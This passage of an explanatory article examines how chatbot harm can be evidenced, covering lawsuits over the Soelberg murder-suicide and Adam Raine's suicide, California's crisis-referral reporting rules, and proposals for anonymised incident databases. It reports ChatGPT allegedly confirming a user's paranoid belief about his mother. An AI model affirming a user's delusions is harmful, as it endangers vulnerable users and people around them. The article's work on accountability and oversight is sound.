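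The plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is as difficult in court as in a case report. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the complaint in a separate federal lawsuit also mentions his divorce and struggle with alcohol. OpenAI denies responsibility for the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

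Lawsuits could produce evidence that researchers can't get, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. They also expose people more than most research does, because complaints quote private chats under real names. Those chats may contain accusations against relatives who never used the chatbot.

### What companies will have to report

California requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to publish how they do it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* will require companies to tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish the data.

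The reports must not include any personal information, so they should expose nobody, but they will also reveal little about harm. If a company's referrals double from 100,000 to 200,000, it may have more users in crisis, more users overall or more sensitive software. The law doesn't require counts of delusions or regretted messages. California's September 2026 law adds annual risk assessments and independent child-safety audits (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, 2026), but these concern children, and most of the people in the studies of delusional spirals were adults.

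Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline incidents with independent researchers and health authorities through secure databases. Like doctors' reports of drug side effects, these records could reveal a new problem quickly but not how common it is, because many incidents would go unnoticed.

A record of a regretted message could be useful even if it included only that the chatbot wrote the whole text, the user sent it to a former partner unchanged, and the user regretted it within a day. Thousands of people could match that description. A record of a delusional spiral would need to include how the beliefs changed over weeks, what the chatbot replied, and whether the user lost sleep or stopped taking medication. A relative could recognise the user from that history even without a name, so the most informative records would need the strictest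 limits on who can read them.
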